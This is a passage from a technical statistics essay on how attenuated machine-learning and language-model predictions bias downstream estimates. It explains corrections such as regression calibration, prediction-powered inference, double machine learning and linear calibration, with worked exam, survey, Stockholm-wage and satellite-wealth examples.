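Extra features help if they respond to the same underlying quantity, because their errors partly cancel. With p equally good readings, the factor becomes p/(p + (s/r)²), so four exams instead of one would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. Features that vary independently and each account for their own part of the outcome don't help in this way. Many points in a star's spectrum respond to the same property of the star, so the bias there is smaller than the one-feature formula suggests. Ting still finds a bias of around 1 per cent in simulated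 high-resolution spectra with a signal 100 times the noise.

The flattened line is still the right one for prediction. Someone guessing a new student's salary from a single mark should add €2,000 per point, since a high mark is partly luck. *Ratios* (2007), a statistical guide, lists this among the cases where ordinary regression is appropriate despite errors in the explanatory variable. However, the new data must have the same noise as the old. If the next students' marks are averages of four exams, the best prediction of ability is 0.8 times the average mark, with a risk of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the old rule of halving the mark.

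### Best predictions as explanatory variables

The researcher can fix the salary regression by halving every mark first. Halved marks are half as spread out, so the slope doubles to €4,000, the correct value. This works because a student's ability equals X/2 plus an error that is uncorrelated with X/2. Salary therefore equals a constant plus 4,000 times X/2 plus terms uncorrelated with X/2, and least squares recovers the 4,000. Statisticians call this kind of error *Berkson error*. It is uncorrelated with the reported value, whereas ordinary measurement error is uncorrelated with the true value.

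*Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001) shows that data that are optimal predictions of the truth cause no bias as an explanatory variable in a regression, but bias the slope toward 0 as the outcome. Raw measurements bias the slope toward 0 as an explanatory variable and cause no bias as the outcome, as the two examples show.

| Measure of ability | Effect of tutoring on ability (true value 0.4) | Salary per unit of ability (true value €4,000) |
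|---|---|---|
| True ability | 0.4 | €4,000 |
| Mark, X | 0.4 | €2,000 |
| Best prediction, X/2 | 0.2 | €4,000 |
| Penalised prediction, 0.4X | 0.16 | €5,000 |

None of the three substitutes gives both answers, and the penalised rule gives neither. It exaggerates the effect on salary because its predictions are less spread out than those of the regression function.

Epidemiologists routinely use this repair, called *regression calibration*, for quantities such as diet that people report inaccurately. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) explain in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* that the noisy measurement must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the true value carries, and that the prediction must use every other variable in the regression. If the salary researcher controls for school but predicts ability from the mark alone, the slope falls to about €3,100,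 because X/2 is no longer the best prediction within one school. Adding the school to the prediction brings the slope back to €4,000.

The opposite mismatch, in which the prediction uses a variable that the regression omits, also causes bias. Boe and colleagues studied potassium intake and high blood pressure in a cohort of 16,415 Hispanic and Latino people in the United States. They predicted intake from participants' reported diets and characteristics such as age, income and supplement use, with a formula fitted to a subgroup with urine tests. When the blood-pressure regression included the same characteristics, a 20 per cent higher intake was associated with 24 per cent lower odds of high blood pressure. When they dropped supplement use from the regression but not from the prediction, the odds were only 10 per cent lower, and the confidence interval included zero effect. They also found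 that the usual standard error, which treats the prediction formula as known, was 11 per cent too small.

Economists have relied on the same idea to study how a teacher's measured effect on test scores relates to pupils' later lives. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct* (2025) disputes the widespread belief that shrinking the estimated teacher effects is enough to remove the attenuation. The two-school example shows one way shrinkage can fail, since shrinking toward the overall average is wrong for a regression that compares teachers within schools.

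### Yes/no labels

The explanatory variable is often membership of a group. When lending records do not give the borrower's race, US regulators looking for racial disparities use surname and address to estimate the probability that the borrower belongs to each group. An analyst can put that probability into the regression, or label everyone above one half as a member and everyone else as a non-member.

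Suppose half of the borrowers have a probability of 0.8 of belonging to a minority group, the other half have a probability of 0.2, and members pay $100 more than comparable non-members. The extra payment averages $80 in the first half and $20 in the second. The halves differ by $60 in payment and 0.6 in probability, so a regression on the probability gives the correct gap of $100. If each borrower is instead given the more likely yes/no label, the halves differ by 1 on the label and the estimated gap is $60. This is 40 per cent too small, even though the labels are right for 80 per cent of borrowers.

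Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, proves that the predicted probability of group membership recovers the group effect under fairly strict conditions. Among borrowers with the same values of the control variables, the probability must be calibrated and must still vary, so the model that produces it needs information that the controls lack. The probability must also be related to the outcome only through membership and the controls. An address could easily violate this last condition by affecting the loan terms directly.

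Kurbucz's *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) gives a formula for the share of the effect that remains after probabilities are converted to labels. An analyst can compute this share without seeing outcomes. In simulations where the probabilities contained little information beyond the controls, using a threshold of one half to label cases as members kept only 25 per cent of the effect, and using a threshold of 0.9 kept 17 per cent.

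The loss can be much smaller. Kurbucz also used census data on 30,162 people to estimate the difference in years of education between those earning above and below $50,000, adjusting for age, sex and working hours. The true difference was 2.02 years. When the classifier was trained on 2,000 labelled people, its yes/no labels recovered about 92 per cent of that difference, while its probabilities overestimated it by 1.19 years. An ordinary regression on the 2,000 labelled people did better than both.

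Kurbucz attributes the overshoot to the difficulty of estimating how the education figures and the probabilities depend on the controls. The classifier's use of occupation is another likely cause, because occupation is related to education even among people with the same income. This would also push up the yes/no estimate, so part of that estimate's apparent accuracy may come from two offsetting errors.

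Language models now produce many such labels. In simulations reported in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), using a model's probabilities instead of its yes/no labels gave smaller errors in the regression coefficient in seven of eight settings, before any correction with human labels. Dennis Aigner showed in 1973 that misclassification in a yes/no explanatory variable pulls its coefficient toward zero. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) adds that a language model's mistakes can be related to the outcome. In its LinkedIn data, the model tended to miss the better-paid members of the treated group, and these misses accounted for all of the bias, which a bigger sample would not have reduced.

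### Survey answers simulated by language models

Some researchers go further and give a language model a description of a particular person, then ask it to answer a whole survey as that person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared such answers with those of the real people in four public datasets. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real answers. The median ratio was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three datasets and 0.99 in the fourth, where GPT-3, an early model, answered questions from a US election survey.

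In the dataset with the ratio of 0.63, the simulated answers were less spread out than the real answers but still too spread out to be best predictions. They accounted for only 4.4 per cent of the variance in how far people departed from the average answer to each question. The best predictor with that R² would have a ratio of √0.044, or 0.21, about a third of the ratio for the simulated answers.

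Regressing the simulated answers on the real ones gives a slope of about 0.13, which is their correlation (0.21) times the ratio of the simulated spread to the real one (0.63). If a variable were related to the simulated answers only through the real ones, a researcher using the simulated answers would find about an eighth of its true slope. The actual loss depends on the variable, because the prompts contain characteristics such as age and education, which can affect the simulated answers directly.

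Widening the spread does not solve this. When the researchers behind that dataset fine-tuned the model by training it further on people's earlier answers, the ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But Ahn and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model captured less of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's. The typical gap between its average answers and the real averages also grew, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

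The narrow spread may arise because a description of a person leaves most of their opinions open, rather than from regularisation in the models' training. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and calculated that the descriptions accounted for only 19 per cent of the variance in the real answers. Even the regression function would therefore give predictions with 44 per cent of the real standard deviation. Their two models mostly gave the answer typical of the description, and the variance between repeated answers to the same description was only 12 per cent of the variance that the descriptions leave unexplained among real people. Suchecki and Florès think that training on human feedback may contribute, since earlier work found that it makes models' outputs less diverse, but they do not treat this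 as established.

The prompt can also narrow the spread by itself. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares answers to 1,310 questionnaire items from 50 models. When the models were prompted to simulate humans, the typical variance of their answers was 61 per cent lower than under a neutral prompt.

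## Correcting a pooled estimate with a labelled sample

A researcher who can learn the true outcome for some cases can measure the predictions' average error on those cases and subtract it from the pooled estimate. This works with any model, however biased, as long as the researcher draws the labelled cases at random and the model has not trained on them.

### Predict, measure the error, subtract it

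Suppose the education ministry wants to estimate the average ability of a large population of students. A model predicts ability from marks and other school records for 10,000 of them. The ministry picks another 200 students at random from the same population and gives each enough exams to establish their true ability. These 200 students form the labelled sample, and the model predicts their ability as well.

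The ministry first averages the 10,000 predictions. For each labelled student, it then subtracts the true ability from the prediction, and the average of these 200 differences is an estimate of the model's mean error. Subtracting it from the first average gives

corrected estimate = average of g(X) over the N unlabelled cases − average of [g(X) − Y] over the n labelled cases.

The two averages come from different students, so their errors are independent and their variances add:

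standard error = √(V_g/N + V_e/n).

V_g is the variance of the predictions, and V_e is the *residual variance*, the variance of the errors g(X) − Y. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose ability has a variance of 1, the model's predictions have a variance of 0.75 and its errors have a variance of 0.25, and the predictions are 0.1 too high on average.

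| Estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 predictions, uncorrected | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| 200 labels alone | 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The naive estimate has by far the smallest standard error, but it misses the truth by more than 11 times that error. The corrected estimate is about twice as precise as the average of the 200 true abilities. Without a model, the ministry would have to label about 755 students to match that precision.

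Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. Using a million predictions instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.036 to 0.035, while doubling the labels to 400 would lower it to 0.026.

### Why the model can be wrong

*MEC* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives a short proof that the corrected estimate is unbiased for any fixed predictor. On average, the mean prediction for the unlabelled cases equals the population mean of the predictions. The mean error in the labelled sample equals, on average, the population mean of the predictions minus the population mean of the outcomes. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the population mean of the outcomes. Even if a rule predicts the same number for everybody, that number cancels and the estimate is the average of the labels.

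Survey statisticians used this formula, which they call the *difference estimator*, long before machine learning. Carl-Erik Särndal and colleagues cover it in a 1992 textbook on survey sampling. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their estimate of a mean is the difference estimator. They extended the idea to quantiles, including medians, and to regression coefficients, using predictions from any machine-learning system. They also gave it the name most researchers now use, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI).

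Surveys often sample some cases with a higher probability than others. The correction still works if the researcher knows each case's probability of being labelled, π. Each case then gets a corrected value,

g(X) + (S/π)(Y − g(X)),

where S is 1 for a labelled case and 0 for any other. Suppose the agent's rule prices a flat at €300,000 when it really sold for €280,000, and the tax office looks up each flat's sale price with probability 0.02. In thousands of euros, the corrected value is 300 if the office does not look up the flat, and 300 − 20/0.02 = −700 if it does. Its average over the random draw is

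0.98 × 300 + 0.02 × (−700) = 280,

which is the true price. Nobody should use these values for single flats, since −€700,000 is absurd, but their average over thousands of flats is an unbiased estimate of the average price.

The corrected value equals the true price on average, however poor the prediction, because the office looks up prices at random with a probability it knows. The prediction affects only how much the corrected value varies. Here its standard deviation is 140, and it would be 70 if the rule had priced the flat at €290,000. If the rule predicted 0 for every flat, the formula would become the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* of 1952, which weights each sampled outcome by one over its sampling probability. That estimator is also unbiased, but usually much less precise.

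In 2023 the political scientist Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed *design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which uses these corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression. It is meant for researchers who have a language model label a large set of texts and people label a random sample of them. Before correcting the model's predictions, DSL improves them by training another model on the human labels to predict how a person would label each text.

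### Which predictions help

When unlabelled cases far outnumber labelled ones, the corrected estimate of a mean is more precise than an estimate from the labels alone if the prediction errors vary less than the outcomes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent condition that the variance of the predictions must be less than twice their covariance with the outcome.

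In the exam example, raw marks have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with ability, so using them in the correction gives the same precision as ignoring them. Halved marks have a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.5, so using them halves the variance of the estimate. The residual variance is the risk minus the squared mean error, so the predictor with the lowest risk is close to ideal here, even though it gives a poor naive estimate. Its attenuation does no harm because the labelled sample measures the resulting bias. A researcher who plans to correct can therefore set the penalty by cross-validation as usual, without undersmoothing.

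A weak model can make the corrected estimate worse than one based on the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, reduces this risk by multiplying all the predictions by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimated variance. When λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labels. For raw marks the best λ is about one half, which turns them into halved marks. Song and colleagues point out that PPI++ corresponds to another old survey method, the generalised regression estimator.

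λ also has to be estimated from the labels, and the estimate is poor when the sample is small. Song and colleagues cite a proof that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on using the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is about 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.25 with 18.

### Shares, gaps and slopes

Subtracting the overall mean error corrects only the overall mean. To correct the estimated effect of its tutoring programme, the ministry has to measure the error in that estimate. With halved marks as predictions, the gap between tutored and untutored students was 0.2 instead of 0.4. Suppose the ministry measures the true ability of 100 randomly chosen students in each group. Among these 200 students, the gap in predictions is on average 0.2 smaller than the gap in ability. Adding this difference to the original estimate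 gives 0.4, with a standard error of 0.105, compared with 0.141 if the ministry used only the 200 measured abilities.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same approach for other figures. The analyst computes the figure from the predictions, uses the labelled sample to estimate how much it changes when predictions replace true outcomes, and adjusts for that change. For the share of students below a threshold, the analyst compares the share of predictions below it with the share of true abilities below it in the labelled sample.

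This removes the bias but does not always add much precision. In the exam example, 5 per cent of students have an ability below −1.645, but only 1 per cent of the predictions are that low. Correcting the 1 per cent figure with 200 labels gives 5 per cent on average, with a standard error of 1.52 percentage points, against 1.54 for the labels alone. Most students below the threshold have predictions above it, so knowing which side of it a prediction falls on helps little. The predicted probability of being below the threshold is more informative, and correcting that instead lowers the standard error to 1.38 points.

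*Beyond Hard Labels* reports the same pattern for text labelled by language models. It compared the probabilities from three models with the yes/no labels derived from them, on three datasets. After a direct correction with human labels, the probabilities gave errors in the regression coefficients that were 3 to 21 per cent smaller in all nine comparisons.

The correction adds no precision to regression slopes when the model is a linear formula in the regression's own variables. Suppose the ministry regresses ability on family income and age, and its model is linear in both. Regressing the predictions on income and age returns the formula's coefficients. Regressing the errors on them in the labelled sample returns the formula's coefficients minus the least-squares coefficients for the labels. The correction subtracts the second set from the first, so the formula cancels and only the estimate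 from the labels remains. Zhang, Ye and Li (2026), in *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression*, prove that this happens however accurate the formula is, and that tuning λ does not help. To add precision, the model must use something that the regression lacks, such as exam marks, a text or an image, or capture a curve that the straight-line regression misses.

Song and colleagues saw the effect in data on house prices at 46,418 locations. They treated 1,000 prices as known and regressed price on income, night-time lights and road length. When the model predicted prices from the same three variables, the corrected intervals were about as wide as those from the 1,000 known prices alone, and sometimes wider. Adding an artificial variable closely related to price made the corrected intervals much narrower.

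### Wages in Stockholm in 1920

Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, tried the correction on tax records that give the names, incomes and genders of 3,271 people in Stockholm. They treated the genders as unknown and predicted them from the names, using a simple classifier trained on 2,000 Scandinavian names. The classifier was right for 81 per cent of people. Nearly everyone it classified as a woman was a woman, but it classified a third of the women as men.

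Those misclassified women lowered the average income of the people guessed to be men, which narrowed the estimated gap. With the true genders, the difference in log income between women and men was −0.822, so a typical woman earned about 56 per cent less than a typical man. With the guessed genders, it was −0.713, or about 51 per cent less. The guesses understated the gap by 13 per cent on the log scale.

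Johansen and colleagues then gave every person a 10 per cent chance of having their true gender revealed, which produced 326 labels, and applied DSL. Although gender is the explanatory variable here, not the outcome, a regression slope depends on averages that involve gender, which can be corrected in the same way as a mean. The corrected gap was −0.814 (95 per cent interval −0.909 to −0.719). The interval contains the true gap and just excludes the naive one.

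The corrected estimate missed the truth by only 0.008, which is closer than one should expect with a standard error of about 0.05. The gain in precision is better evidence that the correction helped. The interval was 36 per cent narrower than the one from the 326 labels alone, about the same improvement as labelling 800 people instead of 326.

### Labels that the model has already seen

The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes the model was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. A researcher with few labels may want to train the model on them too. The model's errors on those cases are then smaller than on new ones, so the correction removes too little bias and the standard error is too small.

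Song and colleagues tested this on the house prices, training a model on 1,000 outside cases plus the same 1,000 labelled cases they used for the correction. The 90 per cent intervals were about a third as wide as those from the labels alone, but for three of the four coefficients they contained the true value only about half the time. When they trained the model only on the outside cases, coverage returned to about 90 per cent. Reuse did no visible harm when the outside training set had 23,000 cases, because adding 1,000 more had little influence on the model.

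Researchers without a separate training set can use *cross-fitting*. They divide the labelled cases into folds, as in cross-validation, and for each fold measure the errors of a model trained on the others. Every label then helps both to train a model and to measure error, but no model is tested on a case it was trained on. Lee and Kim average the models, or refit one to all the labels, to predict the unlabelled cases.

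### Unbiased totals from nearest neighbours

National statistical offices need totals that are right for their own country, and they do not want to assume that a model is correct. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, show how to adapt any prediction method for this purpose. They train the model on a random part of the sample, measure its mean error on the rest, and subtract that error from the predictions for everyone outside the sample. They repeat this with many random splits and average the results.

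One experiment tested the method with five-nearest-neighbour prediction on 10,000 satellite images, some of which showed coffee fields. Each trial revealed the true labels of 200 randomly chosen images and estimated the share of coffee fields among all 10,000. With one set of features, the uncorrected share was 1.8 percentage points too low on average over 100 trials, and the correction reduced this to 0.1 points. The corrected estimates varied more between trials, but their typical error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 points. With five features picked at random, the predictions already had little bias, and the correction raised the typical error from 0.9 to 1.0 points.

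Zhang and colleagues also wanted a yes/no label for every image, with the labels adding up to the right total. Choosing the more likely answer for each image would give the wrong total, as it did in the ministry's count of weak students. They therefore assigned each label at random according to its predicted probability, which gives the right total on average but makes individual labels less accurate. If a fifth of the images of some kind show coffee, labelling them all "no" is right 80 per cent of the time, while labelling them at random is right only 68 per cent of the time.

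The correction further reduced the share of correct labels, from 94.4 to 92.2 per cent with the first set of features and from 96.2 to 93.9 per cent with the random ones. Subtracting the same amount from every probability pushes some of them below 0 or above 1, and resetting these to 0 or 1 loses information. With a better set of features, the share fell only from 98.9 to 98.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues think an office that needs an unbiased total may have to accept less accurate individual predictions, since it always publishes totals and only sometimes needs labels for single cases. If the labels do not have to add up to the published total, the office can avoid this loss by correcting only the total.

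### Causal effects

Estimating a causal effect is also a problem of missing outcomes. Each student either receives tutoring or does not, so the ministry never sees the score that student would have had otherwise. To estimate the average score if everyone were tutored, it can predict each student's score under tutoring, then correct the average prediction using the tutored students' actual scores. The tutored students are the labelled sample, and π is the probability of being tutored. In a randomised trial the ministry knows π, and the correction is unbiased for any predictor that was not trained on the same students. Lee and Kim describe PPI as this causal problem with a known and constant π.

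Outside a trial, teachers may send weaker students to tutoring more often, and the ministry has to estimate π from the students' features with a second model. The corrected average is then no longer exactly unbiased. For students with given features, the bias is

(g − f)(1 − π/π̂),

where f is the true average outcome under tutoring, g is the predicted one, and π̂ is the estimated probability. Suppose the outcome model predicts 0.2 too low, and the probability model gives 0.55 when the truth is 0.5. The bias is −0.2 × 0.09, or about −0.018, less than a tenth of the outcome model's own error. If either model is exactly right, there is no bias at all, a property that statisticians call *double robustness*. James Robins and colleagues developed estimators of this form for missing data in the 1990s.

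The economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues brought the approach to machine learning in 2018 under the name *double machine learning*. Their best-known version assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The researcher predicts the outcome and the treatment separately from the features, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. Regularised models leave some bias in both predictions, but the bias in the estimated effect depends on the product of the two errors, so it is much smaller. With 10,000 cases, for example, two errors of about 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which is about the size of the sampling error. If the product shrinks faster than the sampling error as the sample grows, the bias eventually becomes negligible and ordinary confidence intervals are valid. The method also uses cross-fitting, for the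 same reason as in PPI.

The method cannot correct for a cause that the features leave out. If teachers choose students for tutoring based on motivation, which is not recorded, both models omit it, and the tutored students are not a random sample of students with the same features.

### Whether there are enough labels

Hogg and Villar recommended using only the training labels to relate stellar age to distance from the galactic centre. They concede that removing the bias from predictions could work in principle, but doubt that there are usually enough labels to do it.

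When the labels are a random sample of size n, the estimated mean error has variance V_e/n and the estimated mean outcome has variance V_Y/n, where V_e and V_Y are the variances of the errors and the outcomes. If the errors vary less than the outcomes, a sample too small to estimate the bias precisely gives an even less precise estimate of the mean outcome. Cross-fitting allows the same labels to be used both to train the model and to estimate its bias.

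Correction looks feasible for Hogg and Villar's simulated stars. The bias near the ends of the range was roughly 0.7 units of age, and the 2,048 validation stars provide about 146 for each unit of radius. Even if the errors varied as much as the measured ages do at a given radius, 146 stars would be enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.2. Whether the corrected averages would also be more precise than those from the training labels alone depends on how much the errors vary.

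Having few labels is a better reason to keep the naive estimate than to use the labels alone. The table shows the root mean squared error of each estimate when the ministry's calculation is repeated with different numbers of labels. The last column is for a nearly unbiased model, with a mean error of 0.02 instead of 0.1.

| Labels | Labels alone | Corrected | Naive, mean error 0.1 | Naive, mean error 0.02 |
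|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.022 |

When the mean error is 0.1, it takes about 25 labels for the correction to improve the estimate. When it is 0.02, it takes about 625. The correction replaces a fixed bias with extra variance, which can make the estimate worse if the bias is small. The same problem arises when the ministry wants separate figures for many groups, because 200 labels spread over 20 school districts are only 10 per district.

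*Beyond Hard Labels* tests this correction on records of 4,271 protests and similar events. Regressions that used language models' labels without correction had typical errors of 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points in their coefficients. After correction with 450 human labels the errors were 4.1 to 5.4 points, and the human labels alone gave 5.2. The models' bias was small enough for the uncorrected estimates to be more accurate, but this is known only because every event had a human label. A researcher with 450 labels would not know how large the remaining bias was, and the interval around the uncorrected estimate would not account for it.

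Zhang, Ye and Li's method for regression coefficients treats the measured correction as a noisy estimate of an unknown bias and shrinks it by an amount estimated from the data. The shrinkage accepts some bias in the correction in exchange for lower variance.

Physicists who use the correction have found that the number of labels they need varies widely. In *Machine Learning-Based Estimation of Cumulants of Chiral Condensate via Multi-Ensemble Reweighting*, Choi, Ohno and Tomiya (2025) worked with simulations of quarks, in which some quantities take far more computing time than others. They calculated the slow quantities for a fraction of the simulated states, used part of that fraction to train a model and the rest to correct it, and predicted the slow quantities for the remaining states. They wanted to estimate the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, at the point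 where the matter changes phase.

Using every label for training and none for correction gave a result 7 to 8 standard deviations from the value obtained by calculating everything. With correction, the model needed labels for about 20 per cent of the states if it could use only measurements that took little computation. When it was also given one of the more computationally demanding quantities, calculated for every state, 1 per cent was enough, and the total computation fell to about 26 per cent of the original. With 90 per cent of the labels used for training, so few remained for the correction that the results agreed well only when about 23 per cent of the states had labels.

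### Labels that are not random

Hogg and Villar make a better argument in passing, that labelled data are usually the best, the earliest or the easiest to obtain. Astronomers measure ages most reliably for bright, nearby stars, and a model may make smaller errors on those than on faint ones. In the ministry's example, suppose the 200 labelled students are volunteers, and the model's mean error is 0.02 for them but 0.1 for the whole population. The corrected estimate is then still 0.08 too high, and its reported standard error of 0.036 does not include this bias. With 2,000 such volunteers, the standard error would be smaller but the bias would remain.

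Using the labels alone does not solve the problem, since the volunteers' abilities may also be unrepresentative. Song and colleagues, for example, chose labels so that expensive locations were two, five or ten times as likely to have a known price as cheaper ones. All five versions of the correction they tried gave biased coefficients, as did ordinary regression on the labelled prices. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

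Unequal sampling is harmless when the researcher controls it. An office that deliberately labels more faint stars than bright ones knows each star's chance of being labelled, π, and can use the formula with weights. Samples that somebody else collected are harder to use. If the chance of being labelled depends only on recorded features, the researcher can estimate π and weight by it, provided that every kind of case had some chance of being labelled. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (Li, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) extends the correction to predictions for a population other than the labelled one, assuming that the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both, or that a known kind of transformation links them.

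Neither repair works if the chance of being labelled depends on the outcome itself. The data cannot rule this out, because the outcomes of the unlabelled cases are unknown and comparing the two groups can only reveal differences in their features. Johansen and colleagues therefore insist on a random draw, and warn that convenience samples or improvised estimates of π invalidate both the correction and its standard error. In the Stockholm study, a correction based on 326 random labels removed most of the classifier's bias, which its 81 per cent accuracy had not revealed.

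A random draw also requires that someone can find the true value for every case drawn. Johansen and colleagues find that this is always possible when a model only replaces a human reader, for example in sorting old job titles into occupations. When a model fills in missing values, it is possible only if some source records the true ones. When a model produces a new measure that no person could check, there are no labels to draw, so they recommend comparing the measure with related ones and testing it where it should show no effect.

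## Rescaling predictions without new labels

Researchers can subtract the measured error from a pooled estimate only if they have true outcomes for a random sample of the population they are studying, and often they cannot get those outcomes. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which record living standards across much of Africa, cost millions of dollars, and the US agency that coordinated them lost much of its funding in 2025. But older cases with known outcomes usually exist, because training the model required them. Researchers can use these cases to measure how attenuated the predictions are, and then reverse the attenuation in later studies.

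### Linear calibration

The simplest version is *linear calibration*. The researcher takes cases that have known outcomes but played no part in training, and regresses the predictions on the outcomes:

g(X) = kY + m + e.

The slope k is the attenuation factor, m is the intercept, and e is whatever else moves the prediction. Solving for Y and leaving out e gives

calibrated prediction = (g(X) − m)/k.

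Among cases with a true outcome of y, the original predictions average ky + m, so the calibrated ones average y.

In the exam example, the rule X/2 has k = 0.5 and m = 0. Calibration doubles each prediction, which gives back the raw mark X. The estimated effect of the tutoring programme also doubles, from 0.2 to the correct 0.4. Its standard error doubles from 0.032 to 0.063, which is larger than the 0.045 the ministry would get using the students' true abilities.

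The estimate of k is itself uncertain. With 200 held-out students, its standard error is about 0.035, or 7 per cent of its value. If the ministry's k is 7 per cent too low, every effect it estimates with that k will be about 7.5 per cent too large, however many students take part in each trial.

### Three scalings of one mark

Calibration corrects the predicted gap between groups but makes individual predictions less accurate. The table compares three multipliers for the mark. Multiplying by 0.5 gives the lowest risk, multiplying by 0.707 gives the predictions the same variance as ability, and multiplying by 1 is linear calibration.

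| Prediction | Risk for one student | Gap between groups, as a share of the truth | Share of students below −1.645 (truth: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5X | 0.50 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.707X | 0.586 | 71% | 5% |
| X | 1.00 | 100% | 12% |

A ministry needs differently scaled predictions to advise a student, to count the students who need help and to evaluate a programme. The middle row gives the correct share only because abilities and marks are both normally distributed. Calibration removes the 0.5X that a researcher needs when using ability to explain salaries, so it is worth keeping the original predictions.

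Calibration increases the risk more when the features are less informative. If the outcomes have variance 1 and the best predictor has a given R², its risk is 1 − R² before calibration and 1/R² − 1 after. Calibration raises the risk from 0.10 to only 0.11 at an R² of 0.9, but from 0.75 to 3 at an R² of 0.25. Predicting the average for everybody has a risk of 1, so when R² is below 0.5, the calibrated predictions are worse for individuals than predicting the average.

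### When the old k is the wrong one

Linear calibration gives the right gap between groups if the average prediction rises in a straight line with the true value, k and m are the same in the new population as in the held-out data, and e is unrelated to the group or treatment under study.

The straight line fails if, for example, many strong students reach the exam's maximum mark. Predictions for those students hardly differ, and dividing by the same k for everyone widens the gaps among them too little.

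The second condition is easier to meet than it looks, because k measures how much predictions change with ability, which doesn't depend on how much ability varies. Within either of the two schools, ability has a variance of 0.64 instead of 1, and marks explain only 39 per cent of it instead of 50. But students one unit apart in ability still have predictions 0.5 apart on average, so the old k is still right. If the exam changes so that marks rise by only 0.8 for each unit of ability, the old k will be wrong, and the calibrated effect of tutoring will be 80 per cent of the true effect.

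*Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) states a condition of this kind for satellite images. Given the outcome, the treatment and other recorded characteristics, the images must have the same distribution in the new study as in the older data. This is plausible when the outcome physically affects the image, as when burning a field changes how its soil reflects light. The condition can hold even if payments to farmers who stop burning have different effects in the two places. The older data must also cover every level of the outcome that occurs in the new study.

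The condition on e is the one most likely to fail. In the exam example, if the tutors also teach exam technique, calibration turns the uncorrected effect of 0.35 into 0.7, although the true effect is 0.4. The condition can also fail if the model uses the student's school as a feature, so that the predicted gap of 1.2 between the schools is already correct. Because predictions within each school are still attenuated, k is 0.61 over all students, and dividing by it inflates the gap to almost 2.

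The held-out regression of predictions on outcomes does not reveal either problem, because its slope is the same whether or not a particular group's average is attenuated.

### Wealth maps from satellite images

Markus Pettersson, Connor Jerzak and Adel Daoud compared linear calibration with three other corrections, including PPI, in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. They wanted many teams to be able to use one team's wealth map of Africa to evaluate aid programmes, without collecting new surveys for each.

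Their data came from about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries. Each cluster was a village or neighbourhood where interviewers visited 20 to 30 households. The outcome was a wealth index from 0 to 100 based on household possessions. A neural network predicted each cluster's average from a satellite image of the surrounding 6.7 kilometres. They used three fifths of the clusters for training and one fifth for calibration, and kept the last fifth as the "new" population.

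The network's R² was between 0.74 and 0.76, and the slope of predictions on true wealth, k, averaged 0.79.

They also trained a network with a modified loss that Ratledge and colleagues proposed in 2022. It sorts the training cases into fifths by true wealth, computes the mean error in each fifth, and adds a penalty for the worst one. This raised the slope to 0.99, but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. Rescaling would have lowered R² by about as much. Starting from an R² of 0.75, the formula for the risk after calibration gives 1/0.75 − 1, or 0.33 of the variance, which is an R² of 0.67. So removing the attenuation seems to reduce accuracy, whichever method one uses.

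Even the more accurate map gives little information about a single village. With an R² of 0.75, the standard deviation of the errors is half that of the outcomes. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) built a similar model with the same R² and calculated intervals that contain the true wealth of 90 per cent of neighbourhoods. The median interval was 28.7 points wide. An interval of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and includes about 40 per cent of the neighbourhoods in the data.

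They then classified neighbourhoods by whether the prediction fell below a poverty line of 20. This missed 20 per cent of the neighbourhoods that were truly below the line and wrongly included 13 per cent of those above it. Dividing by k would push more predictions below 20, so it would miss fewer poor neighbourhoods but wrongly include more that are above the line. They instead propose classifying only the clear cases and sending surveyors to the rest.

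### Tweedie's correction

Linear calibration stretches all predictions away from the mean by the same factor. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud favour an alternative, *Tweedie's correction*, which moves each prediction by an amount that depends on how common similar predictions are.

They start from the relation

Y = g + ε,

where the error ε is normally distributed with variance σ² and is independent of the prediction g. This is Berkson error, which suits a predictor close to the regression function. Ordinary measurement error would make the predictions vary more than the outcomes, not less.

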